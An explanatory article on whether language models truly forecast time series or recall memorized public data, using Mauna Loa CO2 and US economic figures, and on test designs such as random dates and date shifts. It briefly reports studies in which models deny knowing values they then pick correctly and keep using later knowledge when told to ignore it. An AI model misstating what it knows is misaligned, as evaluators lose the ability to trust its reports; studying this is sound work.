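# Testing whether language models forecast or remember: random dates and interpolated values from public data

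## What a forecasting test is meant to measure

Time-series forecasting is the estimation of a quantity's later values from its earlier ones. A series is a quantity, such as monthly unemployment or the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, recorded at successive dates. Forecasters usually fit statistical models to a series' past values. Researchers have recently also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to continue text from very large collections of it. Unlike the earlier data used to fit a statistical model, a language model's training text may contain the figure that the evaluator asks for. A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out from the data in its prompt or remembered it.

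### From a table of figures to a forecast

A language model reads and writes text, so the evaluator must first convert the series to text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dropped the decimal point, put spaces between digits and commas between values, and let the model continue the string. Three CO2 readings of 429.2, 430.2 and 429.5 would become "4 2 9 2 , 4 3 0 2 , 4 2 9 5". A model processes text in chunks called tokens. GPT-3 splits the number 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole division. Adding spaces forces it to use one token per digit. LLaMA-2, the other main model in the study, already splits numbers into digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

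Because the same prompt can produce a different continuation each time, Gruver and colleagues drew about twenty continuations and took the median at each date as the single best forecast. They could also get a range from the spread of the draws. (The span from the second-lowest to the second-highest of twenty draws, for instance, contains 90% of them.) Current models can also take a plain table of dates and values and return, on request, one number or a low and a high estimate. A dated prompt identifies which entry of which public table the model would have to remember, whereas the digit strings used in 2023 contained no dates. Even so, Gruver and colleagues considered leaked test data an important concern, because the models' developers had not disclosed the training data, and they added tests on data that could not have been in it.

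The monthly CO2 concentration at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, is a convenient example. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography has measured it since March 1958 and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) since May 1974. The unit is parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules in a million molecules of dry air. According to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, each monthly record, the one figure an official source publishes for a month, is an average of daily averages and stands for the middle of the month. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2025*, a yearly report by Betts, Jones and colleagues from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, gives the Scripps values for 2024. The next report, *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, gives those for 2025. The figures for November and December 2024 and for December 2025 are provisional.

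| Month | 2024 (ppm) | 2025 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 422.6 | 426.4 |
| February | 424.3 | 427.0 |
| March | 425.2 | 427.7 |
| April | 426.3 | 429.2 |
| May | 426.7 | 430.2 |
| June | 426.6 | 429.5 |
| July | 425.4 | 427.6 |
| August | 422.7 | 425.2 |
| September | 421.6 | 424.1 |
| October | 422.1 | 424.3 |
| November | 423.6 | 425.9 |
| December | 425.0 | 427.2 |

Suppose an evaluator shows a model the eighteen records from January 2024 to June 2025 and asks for the September 2025 value. June 2025 is the forecast origin, the last date whose data the model gets. September 2025 is the target date, and the horizon is the three months from origin to target. The September value, 424.1 ppm, is the held-out value, which the evaluator leaves out of the prompt and uses to score the forecast.

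### Three inputs

Any such forecast is a function of three things:

forecast = *f*(*D*, *t*, *M*)

*D* is the data in the prompt, *t* the target date, and *M* whatever the model stored in training. The evaluator wants to know what the model can infer from *D*, and *t* should only identify the value to give. Ideally the answer would not depend on *M*, but a model that had stored nothing could not read a number, so the evaluator has to decide which parts of *M* the model may use.

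A forecasting test should not reward exact recall, in which the model reproduces the published 424.1 from memory and could do so even if *D* were blank. A model could have memorized the value because the record is public. Lan and Keeling provide the complete monthly record as a text file on the data page of *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, and a university website carries an older plain-text copy, Keeling and Whorf's *Atmospheric CO2 concentrations (ppmv) derived from in situ air samples* (2001), with monthly values from 1958 in rows. Models remember some public series of this kind.

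Approximate recall is harder to spot. A model may have stored NOAA's figure for a month but not Scripps's. *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 2025) reports that for May 2025 NOAA's figure was 430.5 ppm and Scripps's was 430.2 ppm. Or the model may have stored only the 2025 average, 427.0 ppm. September 2024 was 2.7 ppm below the average for its year, and subtracting the same amount from 427.0 gives 424.3 ppm, which is within 0.2 ppm of the held-out value for September 2025. The model's answer would then depend on data from after the forecast origin, even though the September 2025 figure was never in its training data.

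Using general knowledge of how such series behave is different from recalling their values. CO2 at Mauna Loa rises until about May, falls to a low that usually comes in September, and is higher each year than the year before. Someone who knows this can see from the prompt that June 2025 was 2.9 ppm above June 2024, add 2.9 to the 421.6 of September 2024, and forecast 424.5 for September 2025. This is a good and legitimate forecast, though it happens to miss by a little more than the one from the remembered average. A fair criterion is whether the knowledge would still help with a date that is actually in the future, as the seasonal pattern would and the 2025 average would not. For some uses, even knowledge of the seasonal pattern is unwelcome. For example, a famous series is a poor choice if the evaluator wants to know how well a model finds structure in numbers it has no reason to recognise.

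A model can also have learned about later events without having stored any value of the series. The Met Office's forecast for 2020 shows how much this information may help. The Met Office first expected CO2 to be 2.74 ppm higher in 2020 than in 2019. When it became clear that the Covid-19 pandemic would cut emissions, the Met Office revised the expected rise to 2.48 ppm, and the observed rise was 2.52 ppm. A language model that is given data up to December 2019, but was trained on text written afterwards, can make the same correction.

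### Training cutoffs and other routes for later information

The cleanest test is to ask about the future and wait for the outcome. But a monthly series yields only twelve new records a year, and evaluators seldom want to wait that long. So they backtest, which means restricting the system to what was known at some past date and asking about the time between then and now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which later information gets past that restriction. Its examples are mostly forecasts of news events, but the same leaks can occur when forecasting numbers.

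One is contamination, which occurs when the training data contain test answers or data that reveal them. It works through *M*, and the usual defence is the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. An evaluator picks target dates after the cutoff and assumes that the model cannot know the answers. Paleka and colleagues think evaluators who do this trust the cutoff too much. Developers state a cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that a test is valid, and the date may not cover user feedback used in later training. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and reported no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When its instructions put the cutoff at November, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. As Paleka and colleagues say, this is only suggestive,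 because the press had discussed such a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

The model's release date is a firmer bound, since most developers do not alter a version after releasing it. (They may still update the instructions it receives with every conversation, which can include information about recent events.) Paleka and colleagues suggest a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, and add that cutoffs have moved so close to release dates that the two rules may soon give the same date.

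Even with a sound cutoff, a model may have seen other people's forecasts for the test dates. In January 2025 the Met Office published its monthly carbon dioxide predictions for that year, including 423.7 ppm for September. A model whose training ended that spring could not have stored the September measurement, but it could have stored the prediction, and the test would then credit it with the Met Office's work. Paleka and colleagues raise the same problem for news questions on which people have already placed public bets.

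If a model can search the web, the answer may enter the prompt as part of *D*, however early the training ended. Restricting the search by date only partly prevents this, because pages change while keeping their old date, and sidebars show current material. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that featured the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 brought up US politics, an association that the date acquired only in 2021. Removing the search tool prevents these leaks, and a test that supplies all its data in the prompt loses little without it.

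Revised data can also reveal later information, though to a lesser degree, even when the model cannot search. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the energy company, which in 2002 restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001; many databases no longer hold the original figures. If an evaluator copies today's version of a series into a prompt dated some years back, the prompt may include corrections that nobody had then. The effect is slight for CO2, since Lan and Keeling expect any revisions to be small, but economic series can change more.

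The question itself can also give away the answer. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that this sort of deduction was possible for at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. Asking for a number on a past date largely avoids the problem, because the evaluator can check any answer at once. But the choice of date can still be a clue if evaluators prefer months in which something happened, because a model can then take being asked about a month as a sign that the figure was unusual.

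### Simple forecasts and measures of error

The persistence forecast repeats the last value shown. For September 2025 it gives the June CO2 figure, 429.5 ppm, which is 5.4 ppm too high because CO2 falls steeply over the northern summer. This forecast needs no model, and a language model that cannot beat it has added nothing to the data in its prompt.

The same-month-last-year forecast repeats the value from twelve months earlier. For September 2025 that is 421.6 ppm, which is 2.5 ppm too low because the method accounts for the season but not the yearly rise. According to *Some simple forecasting methods*, a textbook section, a simple rule like this is sometimes the best method available.

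Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their signs. Over the twelve months of 2025, the same-month-last-year forecast has a mean absolute error of 2.7 ppm. Persistence has an error of 1.2 ppm at a horizon of one month and 3.1 ppm at three, so which baseline is harder to beat depends on the horizon. The Met Office's predictions, all made by mid-January, missed by 0.4 ppm on average, so a small error is not necessarily a sign of recall. Mean absolute error is in the same unit as the series, so an evaluator cannot sensibly average errors in ppm with errors in percentage points of unemployment.

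The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores forecasts that give a range of values, and lower is better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) shows how to compute it from a set of draws. The score is the average distance between the draws and the true value, minus half the average distance between two draws, counting every ordered pair and each draw paired with itself. With draws of 423.9, 424.5 and 425.1 ppm and a true value of 424.1 ppm, the first part is 0.53 and the second is 0.27, for a score of about 0.27 ppm. Draws of 420.5, 424.5 and 428.5 ppm are also centred on 424.5 but score 1.02 ppm, because they are needlessly spread out. If all the draws are the same, the score equals the absolute error. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the range they actually believe in.

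A model that remembers the answer will do well on both measures, so the evaluator has to address memorization through the choice of question. The evaluator picks dates at random, so that nobody can favour interesting months, and computes the held-out value by interpolating between the records on either side of the target date. For 2 September 2025, the result would lie between the mid-August value of 425.2 ppm and the mid-September value of 424.1 ppm. The monthly table does not contain this result, although a model that has memorized both neighbouring values can still come close.

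## What models remember of public series

A researcher can test what a model has stored by asking for a published value without including any data in the prompt. *D* is then blank, so any accuracy in the answer has to come from *M*. Economists have done most of this work, mainly on US series, because some of them want to use language models as stand-ins for past forecasters. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced, so the exact figures are out of date. Current models probably remember at least as much.

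### Unemployment, inflation and share prices

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for one value at a time, such as the unemployment rate in a given month. They used a version whose training data end in October 2023. They tested it on months from January 1990 to September 2023 and, for comparison, on the 17 months from October 2023 to February 2025, whose values the model could not have remembered. For the later months, they falsely told the model that its knowledge ran to the end of 2025. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

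| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| US inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| US ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| US GDP growth (quarterly) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Japanese unemployment | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Chinese unemployment | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Euro area unemployment | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The US unemployment rate is published in tenths of a point. If GPT-4o also answered in tenths, an average error of 0.03 means that at least about two-thirds of its answers were exactly right. The small errors for Japan and China are weaker evidence of memory, because unemployment there changes so slowly that GPT-4o missed by less than 0.1 points even in months after its cutoff. For the euro area, its errors were smaller after the cutoff than before.

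For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, GPT-4o's average error was 0.61% over 8,488 trading days before its cutoff and 16.9% after it. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues split the earlier period, the error was 1.39% for the 1990s, 0.67% for 2000 to 2008, 0.05% for 2009 to 2015 and 0.03% from 2016 on. (The prompts in these runs also stated a false cutoff date, as discussed below.) When GPT-4o was given the two previous closing values for dates after its cutoff, its error was 0.64%, which is a fair guide to what is possible without recall. Its memory of the 1990s was therefore too imprecise to reveal one day's movement, and it got the direction of the day's change right 59% of the time. For dates after 2015, its memory was more than precise enough, and it got the direction right 98% of the time.

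Recall depends on how prominent a series is as well as how recent its values are. GPT-4o's average error for month-end share prices from 2014 on was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies by market value and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that such tests give only a lower bound, because a different prompt may bring out more. In their example, GPT-4o's error on Apple's month-end share price was 36% with no data and 5.9% when the prompt included the two previous months' prices. Most of that improvement needs no memory, since last month's price is a good guide to this month's. However, GPT-4o also got the direction of the change right 84% of the time instead of 73%, and with the same prompt it was right in only about half of the few months tested after the cutoff. The extra data therefore probably helped the model to recall.

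A model can recall a figure when asked for it directly but not use it when asked for a forecast. With two previous closing values in the prompt, GPT-4o got the direction of the S&P 500 right on 81% of pre-cutoff days when asked what the value *was*, and on 49% when asked to *forecast* it. Evaluators cannot assume that a stored figure will go unused, but recall in answer to a direct question does not prove that a forecasting score is inflated.

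### Growth rates and revised figures

In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly figures back to the 1940s. They let it reason step by step and averaged ten answers to each question. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, which weight large misses more heavily than mean absolute errors do.

| Decade | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
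|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude's answers for unemployment and consumer prices were again close to exact in recent decades. The two growth rates, which are annualized changes from the previous quarter, are much noisier. Claude's answers for them followed booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from quarter to quarter. Better memory may not explain all of the improvement over time. As Crane and colleagues point out, the economy became calmer, and a model that remembers only a smoothed version of a series will miss by less when the series moves less.

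Crane and colleagues report GDP errors several times larger than those of Lopez-Lira and colleagues. This is partly because official statisticians revise GDP for years, and Crane and colleagues asked for the final estimate while Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first release instead, the error for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55. Differences between the models, the prompts and the error measures may account for the rest.

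Claude also blended the versions. Over 1980 to 2019, the weighted averages that best matched its answers were:

answer for the revised figure ≈ 0.41 × first release + 0.59 × revised figure

answer for the first release ≈ 0.66 × first release + 0.34 × revised figure

Suppose statisticians first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. The model would tend to give about 2.3% for the first release and about 2.6% for the revised figure. Neither answer matches a published number, so an evaluator who looks only for exact matches would miss the recall.

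Models may also blend their memories of neighbouring periods. Crane and colleagues told Claude to use no data from after a given quarter, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If the model had followed the instruction, the two should have been unrelated. A simple comparison showed no relation. But when they controlled for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectation, each extra point of surprise went with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the years since 1990 (excluding 2020) and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. The relation disappears when all the years are analysed together, including 2020, and Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If the finding holds up, a model's memory of the dates around a target date can reveal something about the target date itself.

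### Recall at the scale of a month's change

An error of 0.1 points is tiny for one series and large for another, so *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scales each question to its series. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering twelve monthly economic series, month-end share prices of 50 companies and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For each number, the model chooses among four values about one typical monthly change apart. To do well, it must know the value to within less than that change.

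Qian and colleagues also tried to keep simple guessing rules from inflating the scores. Picking the option nearest to the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numbers, so they left those numbers out of the knowledge score. Interest rates stayed unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave equal weight to accuracy on rises, cuts and no change. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts. A separate prompt showed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

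| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct where it denies knowing | Recall ends | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | December 2023 |

Dropping every item that GPT-5 claims to know hardly helps to remove remembered answers from a test. It still answered correctly on 75% of the remaining facts from before the end of its recall, compared with 33% of later ones. The gap between what it claimed to know and what it got right was widest for share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right. For instance, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51.

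That need not be concealment, because a model may remember a value well enough to recognise it among four options but not well enough to produce it unprompted, as a forecaster must. FinDendro may therefore overstate how much a model could recall in an open question. The 33% score on later facts, a little above chance, shows that some correct answers come from extending a trend.

The "recall ends" column gives the last quarter in which accuracy was still more than halfway from chance to the model's 2015–2020 level. For GPT-4o and Llama, this quarter comes well before the stated cutoff. Crane and colleagues saw something similar with Claude, whose errors roughly doubled for most series over the year before its cutoff, perhaps because books and papers about a period take time to appear. The months between the end of recall and the cutoff are still not safe to test on. Lopez-Lira and colleagues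 found GPT-4o's figures for US job growth practically perfect over the nine years to September 2023, half a year after the model's recall ends according to FinDendro. FinDendro's average over 63 series is a poor guide to recall of the most famous ones. *FinCutBench* (2026) aims to track recall in more detail, with a new set of questions for each calendar month about financial facts that were hard to infer beforehand.

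### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy would be an instruction. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried several on GPT-4o, asking for US GDP growth and counting an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the true figure. In one version, they gave December 2010 as the model's knowledge cutoff in the system prompt but not in the question. GPT-4o scored 97.6% on quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% on later ones. It scored 40% on quarters after its real cutoff, but there were at most six of them.

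A stated cutoff is a weak instruction, and a direct request had more effect. When the question asked GPT-4o to restrict its knowledge to the end of 2010, the model refused to answer for 32 of the 50 later quarters and got 67% of the others right, which is still not a usable forecast. A direct request also did not always work. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after the previous day, its average error on the daily S&P 500 rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

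FinDendro includes a similar test, in which the prompt sets today's date to the end of the month before the target and asks for a prediction. With this prompt, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%.

Crane and colleagues asked Claude to forecast a quarter's figures as if the date were the middle of the previous quarter. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use all the information from its training, and often somewhat smaller than those of the median professional forecaster. Claude may also be unable to identify which data it should ignore. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers asked it which month's figures were already out. On 20% of days, most of Claude's answers for at least one of 13 economic series named a release that had not yet come out.

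In the widest comparison, which concerns news events, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*). Some questions had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and others after them. The score was the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of questions.

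To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before one DeepSeek model's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Models trained to reason at length before answering had larger gaps than the others. Yet nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it is a poor way to check for leaks.

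Hiding names and dates works somewhat better but is not reliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced every name, place, date and number in company executives' opening statements to investors with a placeholder. GPT-4o still identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of those from small companies. It could name the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's statements, but for less than 10% of the statements from most other companies. A forecasting prompt has to include the numbers, and a sequence of numbers may be enough to reveal which months it covers.

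### Can a test on known data measure skill at all?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that it cannot, and offer a proof. Let *M*₁ be what the model has stored, and *M*₀ what the same training would have stored using only data up to the forecast origin. The evaluator wants *f*(*D*, *t*, *M*₀) but observes *f*(*D*, *t*, *M*₁).

Suppose the model answers 424.1 ppm for September 2025. A copy trained only on data up to June 2025 might also have answered 424.1, or it might have answered 426. The real model's answer is the same either way, so the evaluator can't use it to determine what the copy would have answered. Instructing the model to ignore later data doesn't help, because the evaluator can't see whether the instruction worked. Even a bad forecast is ambiguous, since the model may be imitating a worse forecaster. Retraining the model to "forget" later data leaves the same doubt, since the model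 may only have learned to withhold that data.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is so strong because it assumes nothing about how the two copies are related. Without any such assumptions, no one could learn how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Medical researchers therefore add assumptions they can partly check, such as that a randomly chosen control group resembles the treated one. An evaluator can do the same, and usually doesn't need everything the proof rules out. For example, judging a model's average error doesn't require knowing what its copy would have answered in each case. An evaluator mainly concerned about inflated scores can also worry less about a model that withholds information it has, because that makes the score too low.

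Lopez-Lira and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is a forecast whose origin falls after the training cutoff, because *M*₁ then contains nothing from later than the origin. The second is a task whose answer later knowledge would not change, such as copying a figure out of a table. A forecast from disguised data could also qualify if the model cannot connect the data with anything it remembers. They would accept such a task if the model also did better than a simple baseline, since otherwise a poor score might only mean that the disguise had removed the useful information. The proof does not settle whether random dates and interpolated values achieve this in practice.

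They also warn against using a few months after the cutoff to show that memory didn't affect a test on older data. Suppose a model is right half the time on 17 later months. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 17), or 12 percentage points. If memory raised the model's accuracy on the older data by 10 points, a conventional significance test would detect this about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take around 155 months, or nearly thirteen years. Seventeen months are enough only when the difference is as large as it was for US unemployment, where the error rose from 0.03 to 0.26.

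### Where memory would help

Memory improves a forecast only if the recalled value is closer to the truth than what the model could work out from the prompt. The best forecast of tomorrow's share index is usually close to today's value, so recalling the actual value to within 0.05% is a very large advantage. CO2, which none of these studies tested, is much easier to predict. A model that remembered the monthly values to within 1 ppm would easily beat a three-month persistence forecast but would gain little over a forecaster as good as the Met Office, whose average miss for 2025 was 0.4 ppm. If it remembered them to within 0.1 ppm, it would gain a lot. Recall also helps more at longer horizons, because forecasts made without it get worse further ahead and recall does not.

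Local measurements are promising candidates for series that models have not stored. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature over 1991–2020 at 15,395 points on land. GPT-5 did best, with a root mean squared error of 3.5 °C overall and 1.9 °C at points below 500 metres. Its answers reproduced the broad pattern of hot and cold regions. When asked how much each place had warmed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, GPT-5 gave estimates that averaged 0.96 °C, close to the true 1.05 °C, but had almost no correlation with how warming actually varied from place to place.

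They suggest that models do not piece together a local history from scattered mentions of a place. If so, the monthly record of an obscure weather station would make a better test than national unemployment. But they asked only about averages over decades, so an evaluator would still need to check whether the model knows a particular month by asking for the held-out value without giving it any data (a recall probe).

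## Sampling, shifting and removing dates

If an evaluator has good reasons to use a famous series that models remember, changing the dates can make that memory less useful. "Randomising the dates" can mean any of four operations, which block different kinds of recall. The table applies each to the CO2 example, in which the model gets monthly records up to June 2025 and has to give the value for September.

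| Operation | What the prompt shows | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Random forecast origin | All 18 months up to June 2025, a month that a random draw picked | September 2025 |
| Irregular dates | A random selection from those 18 months | September 2025 |
| Date shift (here 28 years) | "June 1997: 429.5", and so on | September 1997 |
| Relative dates, or none | "Month 18: 429.5", or only the values | Month 21, or the value three places on |

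A random origin and irregular dates both leave true dates in the prompt, so a model that has memorised the figure for September 2025 can still use it. Shifting or removing the dates prevents the model from using the date to recall the figure, but it may still recognise the period from the values.

### Drawing the forecast origin at random

The evaluator lists every month that has enough data before it and a known outcome after it, then picks from the list with a random number generator. With 18 months of data and a three-month horizon, the 132 months from January 2015 to December 2025 contain 112 possible origins.

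Choosing months at random removes the clues that a hand-picked month can give and prevents a model from benefiting from memorized answers to a fixed set of test questions. But a model that has memorized every monthly value in the published record can still recall the one for whichever month the generator picks. Models recall recent economic figures better than old ones. If the same is true of CO2, a draw from the whole record since 1958 will include more months that models recall poorly than a draw from the last ten years.

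*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (Wang, Cheng and Liu, 2025) tests a method called TimeReasoner on random samples from the last part of ten datasets. TimeReasoner asks DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, to forecast from a description of the data, the values in their original units and the original timestamps. It had the lowest mean absolute error of ten methods on five of the datasets. But several of the datasets are public and end years before DeepSeek-R1 came out (the exchange rates, for instance, stop in 2016). The prompt also contains everything a model would need to recall a memorized value, and random sampling cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 did so.

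In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) also drew random windows, but to test whether a model can learn a seasonal pattern from examples. For each of 13 places in Canada, they picked a random three-year period between 1913 and 2017, showed Mixtral-8×7B four months of rainfall and asked for the other 32. They preceded the four months with up to twelve complete three-year periods from the same place as examples. The first few examples improved the forecasts, but further ones made them slightly worse.

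The rainfall prompts included the true years but not the place, so exact recall is unlikely because a model would first have had to identify the weather station from its rainfall. Requeima and colleagues thought that the models had probably seen some of the real data in their experiments, but argued that they were not simply reciting it, partly because they produced a spread of values rather than a single one. This argument is weak because a model with a vague memory of a figure would also produce a spread. Random example windows can also overlap the test window, which puts some of the answers in the prompt, so the evaluator has to exclude such draws.

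Overlap is a problem even when each window has its own prompt, because the results are then not independent. Suppose every month brings a surprise that nobody could have forecast, and a three-month forecast misses by the sum of three surprises. Forecasts from June and from July share two of the three. If the surprises are independent and equally variable, the errors have a correlation of 2/3 for origins one month apart, 1/3 for two months and zero for three or more. Over a long run of consecutive origins, the variance of the average error is then

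1 + 2 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 3

times as large as it would be with independent errors, so thirty consecutive origins are worth only about ten. (This is for errors that keep their sign. The effect on absolute errors is smaller.)

The evaluator should leave at least one horizon between origins. Leaving a whole window is safer, because an unusual month that appears in several prompts can mislead the model several times. But if each window has 18 months of data and a three-month horizon, eleven years contain only six windows that don't overlap. Adding series helps more than adding origins, although an event such as the Covid-19 pandemic affects many series at once.

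The evaluator should also fix the seed, the number that determines what the random number generator picks, before seeing any results. Otherwise the evaluator could keep drawing until a favourable set of dates comes up. Publishing the seed with the code and the list of eligible dates lets others repeat the draw. It also makes the test set public, so later models should be tested with a new seed.

### Drawing irregular dates within the series

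The evaluator can show a random selection of records instead of an unbroken run and ask for the value at another date. In the CO2 example, the selection might be January, April, May and October 2024 and February, March and June 2025. A model that has memorized the published table as a string of numbers cannot continue the string, because no published table contains this sequence. But the target date, September 2025, still identifies one entry in the table, and a model that remembers that entry, or the average for the year, can use that memory without the string. The target date also has to come after the last date shown, because filling a gap between two known values is usually easier than forecasting.

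In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, Biggs and Willis (2026) showed each method 20 randomly selected weeks of the Mauna Loa record between January 2019 and June 2021, or about one week in six. They aimed to improve numerical prediction, not to prevent recall. The table gives mean absolute errors, presumably in ppm, with 95% margins.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model, each date separately | 0.84 ± 0.24 |
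| Language model, one date after another | 1.91 ± 0.41 |
| Small network trained on artificial curves | 1.11 ± 0.18 |
| Network combined with separate language-model predictions | 0.80 ± 0.10 |

The language model, Qwen3.6-27B, came out in April 2026 and had very likely seen the CO2 record in training. But if it were copying stored weekly values, it should have missed by much less than 0.84 ppm, so exact recall cannot explain most of its answers. Approximate recall is harder to exclude. The small network is a useful comparison because it cannot have memorized any CO2 data. The language model did somewhat better than the network when it predicted each date separately, but the margins overlap, and knowing how CO2 varies over a year could account for the difference.

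An evaluator can also list the records out of date order. When Requeima and colleagues tested Mixtral on artificial curves, it predicted better with the known points listed by distance from the target than with them listed in sequence or at random. Listing real records by distance would further break up a memorized sequence, and it might help a model that forecasts instead of remembering.

Gaps can make forecasting harder for reasons unrelated to memory. On one electricity dataset, TimeReasoner's performance fell by 72% when Wang and colleagues deleted some of the input values without marking where they had been. Performance fell less when they marked the gaps, and least when they filled them by linear interpolation. If a model does worse with irregular dates than with a complete table, the evaluator cannot attribute the whole difference to lost recall.

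### Shifting all dates

To shift the dates, the evaluator draws a number of years and adds it to or subtracts it from every date in the prompt, including the target date. The values stay the same, so a model that looks up the stored value for the false date gets a wrong answer. For example, if the CO2 data move back by one year, the prompt asks for September 2024. The recorded value for that month is 421.6 ppm, but the correct answer is still the September 2025 value, 424.1 ppm.

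Shifting a date prevents a model from succeeding by recall only to the extent that the value changes between the two dates. Unemployment in Japan changes so little that a figure recalled for the wrong year may be nearly right, so the evaluator should choose a shift that gives clearly different values.

The shift should be a whole number of years. Moving the CO2 data by six months would put the yearly low in March, and a model that has learned the seasonal cycle would do worse because of it. For monthly data, shifting by whole years is usually enough to avoid this.

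Daily data such as electricity demand and road traffic often depend on the weekday too. A year is one day longer than 52 weeks, or two days longer if it includes 29 February, so most shifts by whole years change the weekdays. A shift of 28 years preserves both the weekdays and the leap years. It contains seven leap days, so it lasts 28 × 365 + 7 = 10,227 days, or exactly 1,461 weeks. This works between 1901 and 2099, but not across 1900 or 2100, which are not leap years. If only the weekdays matter, a shorter shift of 261 weeks preserves them and is within a day of five years.

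Even a 28-year shift does not keep every holiday on the same date. Easter fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 30 March in 1997. The rule also leaves very few shifts to choose from, and large shifts produce implausible data. CO2 averaged about 364 ppm in 1997, so a prompt that gives 429.5 ppm for June of that year contradicts what many models have learned.

### Relative dates, or none

The evaluator can avoid false statements by numbering the months from 1 to 18 and asking for month 21. The model then has no date to look up, but it also has to work out the season from the values, because the prompt no longer shows which month is September. Eighteen months of CO2 data show the yearly cycle clearly enough for this, but six months might not, and a noisier series would need several years. A compromise is to keep the names of the months and number only the years, as in "September of year 2". This gives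 the season without giving a true or a false year. Removing the dates altogether also does not suit irregular data, because the model must assume equal spacing.

*Put the World Back* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) compared four versions of the same questions: with the true times, with times relative to a reference point, with no times, and with times attached to the wrong events. Neither of its two tasks was forecasting. In the first, the model saw an ordered list of events from a basketball game with one event missing, and chose the missing event from four options. It also saw a table of scores with the corresponding row marked. Relative times barely affected the four models tested. The three stronger ones still got 86% to 95% right with no times at all, because they could work out the answer from the order of the events and the marked row.

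In the second task, the model received six to eight news summaries, a series of scores for how hostile or cooperative the events were, and a list of times in random order. It had to choose the true order of the events from four options. Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify how GLM-5.3-Flash reached each answer. The table shows GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy and how often it used each of the three most informative methods, as percentages of its runs.

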